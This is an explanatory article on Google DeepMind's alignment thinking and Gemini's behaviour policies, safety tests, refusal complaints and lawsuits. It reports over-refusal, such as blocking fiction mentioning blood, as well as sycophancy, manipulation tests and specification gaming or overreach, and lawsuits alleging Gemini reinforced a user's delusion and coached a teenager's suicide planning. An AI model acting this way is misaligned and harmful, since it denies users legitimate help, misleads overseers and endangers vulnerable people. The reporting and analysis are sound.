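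Gabriel told Hendrix that assistants competing for things as important as hospital appointments would probably need rules for dealing with one another, such as taking turns. Vallor compared the danger to the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms have caused in financial markets, and argued that learning by trial and error is too dangerous for society when lives are at stake.

The market may work against such cooperation. In the Google Workspace interview, the mathematician Hannah Fry suggested that people will want to buy the assistant that gives them an advantage, just as they would want the driverless car that saves their own life. Gabriel replied that a coordinated system could work much better for everyone. Even if he is right, a company could win customers from cooperating companies by selling an assistant that puts its user ahead of others. The Nature comment proposes common technical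 standards and perhaps "regulatory agents" to monitor other agents, which would make cooperation depend less on each company's goodwill.

### Who decides which claim comes first?

A critic could object that the account identifies conflicts between claims but does not rank the claims. Its list of misalignments relies heavily on the word "disproportionately", and the chapter gives no way to measure it. Rights provide a partial ranking, because they limit what an assistant may do to one person for another's benefit. For conflicts that rights do not settle, Gabriel and Keeling appeal to principles that come from a fair process and that people with different moral views can endorse.

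In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither a user's intentions nor "helpful, honest and harmless" gives an assistant enough guidance when several parties are involved. Both standards also fail to justify an assistant's behaviour to the people it affects, who may not share the developer's values. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that developers should align AI with principles produced by fair processes, and that these principles can vary with the context.

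DeepMind researchers had already tried one such process. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants. Some chose a principle for an AI system without knowing what position they would occupy, a thought experiment associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They prioritised the worst-off more often than participants who knew their position, and were more likely to stand by that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk.

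The studies show that a fair process can change which principle people choose, but not that it would produce an answer on flattery or restaurant bookings. Somebody must also choose the process. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends focusing less on involving people in training and more on making AI accountable to those it affects. It uses unelected officials as an example of this accountability. People can accept their decisions because elected bodies oversee them and because they must give reasons that others can contest. This approach works even when people never agree on the principles.

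The objection therefore still has force. The account helps a developer see whose claims it has overlooked, but it offers little help to a developer that must choose between two legitimate claims today.

### Google's employees as judges of Google

Of the report's 57 authors, 52 were affiliated with Google, including both authors of the alignment chapter, so they were partly judging their own employer's claims. The chapter still warns that commercial incentives may lead developers to make users dependent, and criticises the principles used in training as often opaque and based on "private decisions made by developers". It cites DeepMind's own Sparrow paper among its sources for that criticism. But the misaligned chatbots it names are Microsoft's Tay and Bing Chat. Gemini is not among them, perhaps because the authors had written most of the text before February 2024.

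In *Iason Gabriel*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo wrote that Gabriel expected the report to influence both Google's AI systems and the rules that govern them. Perrigo noted that Google had gone against its own warnings before. Its founders wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers, and Google now makes most of its money from advertising.

According to TNW, the Guardian profile credits Gabriel's work as part of the reason Google trains its models not to pretend to be people. This is modest evidence of the report's effect, since Sparrow already had rules against posing as human in 2022. A case in which Google gave up revenue to protect users' welfare would be stronger evidence, but neither TIME nor TNW describes one. The profile also stresses the commercial pressure on DeepMind, whose chief at the time, Demis Hassabis, had called the AI race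 "wartime".

Gabriel replied that a flattering assistant has no long-term future as a product, so the interests of users and developers should eventually converge. Vallor, who does not work for Google, was less confident. She told Hendrix that the industry's current incentives are "misaligned with the outcomes that we're seeking", and that the public needs a share of decision-making power as well as a voice.

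*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) builds on Gabriel and Keeling's work and proposes a standard that does not depend on a developer's own view of its conduct. Developers would owe users the duties that the law imposes on people in positions of trust, such as loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Because these duties would be owed to users, they would help the dependent user of a companion chatbot more than the diners shut out of the restaurant.

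## What Google asks of Gemini, and how it tests for harm and needless refusal

On 25 July 2024, five months after Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, the company published two documents on how the Gemini app should behave. The policy guidelines list kinds of output that the app should not produce, and *Our approach to the Gemini app* covers how it should treat requests in general. According to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot — and its users* (2024), the documents followed a series of incidents in which Google's AI summaries gave bizarre advice, such as to eat rocks. Both are product policies that set out what Google wants from Gemini, and only tests and users' experience can show how far it complies.

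### Six kinds of barred output

The May 2026 version of the guidelines lists six kinds of output:

| Gemini should avoid | Some of Google's examples |
|---|---|
| Threats to child safety | Material that exploits or sexualises children |
| Dangerous activities | Instructions for self-harm, guides to building weapons |
| Violence and gore | Excessive blood, gratuitous violence against animals |
| Harmful factual inaccuracies | Medical claims that contradict the scientific consensus, false disaster alerts |
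| Harassment, incitement and discrimination | Calls to attack a group, claims that a protected group is less than human |
| Sexually explicit material | Pornography, depictions of sexual assault |

Google's guidelines rely on judgments of degree. They cover violence only if it is sensational, shocking or gratuitous, and factual errors only if they could cause "significant" harm to someone's health, safety or finances. Google adds that "context matters" and that it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. A novelist should therefore be able to get help with a murder scene, but Google doesn't explain how graphic the scene may be.

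### Following directions, with exceptions

In the August 2026 version of its approach page, Google makes serving the user well Gemini's "top priority". Gemini should follow instructions "within certain specific limits" and should not convey opinions unless the user tells it to. Google calls its policy guidelines "narrow" and wants Gemini to decline fewer requests over time. It accepts that people will use Gemini to create things that others find offensive.

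Google gives five sample requests and describes the response it wants to each. One is about the Tide Pod challenge, an internet dare to swallow a capsule of laundry detergent. When a user asks how to do it, Gemini should explain in general terms what the challenge is and describe the risks, but give no detailed instructions. A flat refusal would also withhold the instructions, but it wouldn't help a worried parent who had just heard of the dare.

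Another user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Gemini should explain warmly that the claim is untrue, give the facts, and then mention some popular arguments for it. The user did not ask for the correction, and the policy guidelines do not require it, since they bar only falsehoods that could do significant harm. The correction is also in some tension with Google's wish that Gemini not "pass judgment on your point of view".

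If a user asks for a letter on how lower taxes can support communities, Gemini should write it without adding a correction or counterargument. This is probably because tax policy is a matter of opinion, while the moon landing is a matter of fact, but many requests involve both. If the user wants the letter to rely on a false statistic, it is unclear from Google's examples whether Gemini should write it as requested, correct the figure or decline.

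The 2024 version also had an example of a complete refusal. Axios reported that if someone asked whom to vote for in the next US presidential election, Gemini was to avoid answering and point the user to Google Search. The August 2026 version omits this example. The omission fits Google's aim of refusing less, but it does not prove that Gemini now answers such questions.

### What changed after Sparrow

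Google's guidelines are looser than Sparrow's 23 rules, especially on advice. Sparrow was supposed to give no medical advice. The Gemini guidelines bar only medical information that conflicts with established consensus or evidence-based practice, so Gemini may give sound medical advice. This removes the conflict that probably undermined Sparrow's ban, but the rule is harder to enforce, because judging whether medical advice is right takes medical knowledge that most raters don't need just to recognize it as advice.

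Sparrow also had to avoid claiming opinions or feelings. Gemini should offer a range of views unless the user asks for a particular one. Neither of Google's documents has a rule about claiming feelings, and the approach page asks Gemini to be "genuine, curious, warm, and vibrant". An assistant can sound warm without claiming to have feelings, but a lonely user may not notice the difference.

The guidelines cover less bias than Sparrow's rules against stereotypes and microaggressions did. Google bars malicious attacks on groups and advocacy of discrimination, but treats "overgeneralisations" as a known weakness of language models that Gemini will sometimes show. A distributional harm, such as drawing every chief executive as a white man, therefore breaks none of the six guidelines.

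### No published ranking

The approach page puts Google's limits above the user's instructions. Beyond that, neither document explains how Gemini should rank conflicting considerations, such as when a request has an artistic purpose but the guideline on violence counts against answering it. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" left a similar gap in its four-party account, but a company that trains a model has to settle such conflicts somehow, if only through its raters' judgements.

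In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of AI, compared the behaviour rules that AI developers had published. For Gemini it found "no detailed specification available". It quoted the European Union's code of practice for AI, under which such a specification should set out:

- the principles that the model should follow
- how the model should prioritise different principles and instructions
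- the topics on which it should refuse
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation.

OpenAI's specification was about 28,000 words long at the time, while Google's two documents total roughly 2,000. OpenAI also published a ranking that put its own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. Anthropic had published 58 principles in 2023, some drawn from Sparrow's rules, but the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic left the AI to balance them. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers were in the same position as Google.

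A long specification is useful to outsiders mainly for diagnosing failures, though it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. When Gemini declines a request, a user with only the six guidelines often can't tell whether Google intended the refusal.

### From policy to product

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the company applies its policies. Google trains its models to follow these policies using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which DeepMind also used with Sparrow. Safety filters outside the model catch harmful content, and extra instructions steer the model in particular situations. Users under 18 get stricter protection.

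Developers who build products on Gemini can adjust four filters, which Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The filters score an answer for the probability and severity of harm, and the developer chooses the level at which they block it. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, these four filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Developers cannot change the filters against child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information.

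This is close to the adjustable balance Glaese and colleagues wanted, but the filters can only make a product stricter. They do not change the model's own behaviour, so turning them off does not remove refusals Gemini learned in training. For app users, Google says only that it is "exploring" more control, including adjustable filters.

When Gemini acts on websites through Chrome, Google requires the user's confirmation for sensitive actions such as payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes actions that do not match what the user wants. This check protects the user more than other people, since it would allow the fake restaurant bookings in Vallor's example if the user wanted them.

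Specialists also attack the models before and after release. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Unlike most of Sparrow's raters, this team looks for risks that standard tests might miss. A review forum at Google DeepMind approves each model's release.

### How the model cards measure both errors

Google publishes a model card, a summary of a model's abilities and test results, for each Gemini model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) both compare the new model with an older one on automated safety tests. The changes are in percentage points:

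| Automated test | 2.5 Pro Preview compared with 1.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro compared with 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text answers | −8.6 | +0.10 |
| Safety across languages | −1.87 | +0.11 |
| Safety of answers about images | −2.8 | −0.33 |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 | +0.02 |
| Following instructions safely | +10.9 | Not listed |
| Unjustified refusals | Not listed | −0.08 |

In the 2025 card, negative numbers in the safety rows are improvements because they mean the model broke the rules less often, while in the rows for tone and instructions, positive numbers are improvements.

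All of these figures are differences between two models, and neither card gives the underlying rates, whereas DeepMind's paper on Sparrow did give a rate. A fall of 8.6 points could mean that violations dropped from 10% of answers to 1.4%, or from 40% to 31.4%. Readers also cannot add up the changes across cards to follow Gemini's progress, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

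Gemini 2.5 Pro broke fewer rules than its predecessor and followed instructions better, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Google still named "over-refusals and tone" as the model's main safety limitations, and wrote that refusals could sound "preachy".

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same as 3.0 Pro. Google wrote that it outperformed 3.0 Pro on safety and tone, but by the 2025 convention two of its three safety scores were slightly worse. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Unjustified refusals also changed very little, whichever direction counts as better, and Google called them "low" without giving a figure. Human testers outside the development team found the model about as safe as 3.0 Pro.

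Some failures have more to do with how a model influences its user than with forbidden content. Google reported that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter and agree, but gave no figures in its progress report. Google also tests whether its models can manipulate people. The odds that Gemini 3.1 Pro would change someone's belief were at most 3.6 times those in a comparison without AI. That maximum was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the level at which Google raises an alert.

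Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next leading model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers manipulation again, with independent testing, and assesses "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. An assistant that does this, or exceeds what its user authorised, can be both unhelpful and harmful.

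### Complaints of needless refusals

Users have reported many unjustified refusals, but their reports are weak evidence. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collected complaints about an update to the Gemini app in late August 2026. Users said the app now blocked fiction that mentioned blood or injury, and one said it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's Google Play rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

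The site is anonymous, and it gives two dates for one of its main pieces of evidence, 9 August and 9 September. The second is a day after the article's date. A lower rating also shows only that users were unhappy, not how often Gemini refused.

If the complaints are accurate, the filters are a more likely cause than the model's training. Users described answers vanishing halfway through, and Google Cloud describes filters that can stop an answer in progress and clear it. Tests of the model alone would miss this problem, so a model card could report few unjustified refusals even if app users encountered many. Blocking a story because of a single word would also contradict Google's statement that it considers artistic context.

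### Lawsuits over harmful conversations

The reported harms are far more serious than a blocked story, but the accounts come largely from people who are suing Google. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, sued the company over his son's suicide. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reported the allegations. Gavalas treated Gemini's synthetic voice as his "AI wife" and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. The suit alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" there. He went to the area with knives to intercept a truck, which never appeared, and killed himself a few days later.

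Google replied in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It said that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but "are not perfect". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told O'Brien that this response would suit a bad recipe but was no answer to people's deaths.

Google's account and the family's could both be true. Reminding a user that Gemini is an AI and giving a hotline number are both good answers, but a conversation can contain many such answers and still reinforce a delusion for weeks. A test that scores each answer separately would not detect that.

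The suit seeks several changes, including that Gemini end conversations that involve self-harm. This would prevent it from encouraging a suicidal user, but would also cut off people looking for help. Google chose to keep the conversation open and, according to CTV News, introduced a one-click connection to a crisis hotline that stays on screen for the rest of the conversation. Google also said it had trained Gemini to avoid acting as a human-like companion and to resist simulating emotional intimacy. Gemini now has something close to Sparrow's rule against building a relationship with the user, although Google still asks for warmth on its approach page.

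A second suit, from November 2026, concerns a 13-year-old girl whom the complaint calls Emma. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reported that her school had blocked the Gemini app but she could still use the AI tools in Google Search. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the account of her family's lawyers, identifies the tool as AI Mode, which runs on Gemini. The lawyers allege that it diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Her mother saw her writing a farewell letter, and her father intervened in time.

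Google told AFP, the news agency behind the report, that it was reviewing the claims and took the matter very seriously. It says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. One of the family's lawyers replied that Emma could keep going back. Emma was not using the Gemini app, so that app's policy guidelines do not settle what Google promised her. Still, Google's safety policies for the underlying models also cover content that promotes suicide.

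The lawyers cite research by KORA, a non-profit project, on Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025. By their summary, the model failed dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health and passed only three. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had met its child-safety requirements for launch, but that is a different model, and the tests may also have measured different things. The app's guidelines define threats to child safety as sexual exploitation, and a model could avoid that completely and still respond badly to a distressed teenager.

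Google may be planning to have Gemini notify parents when it detects that their children are discussing self-harm. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, described unreleased code in the Google app that would warn children about these notifications. The feature may never be released. Schenck wondered whether the warning would stop some teenagers from mentioning their troubles at all, in which case neither Gemini nor their parents could help them.
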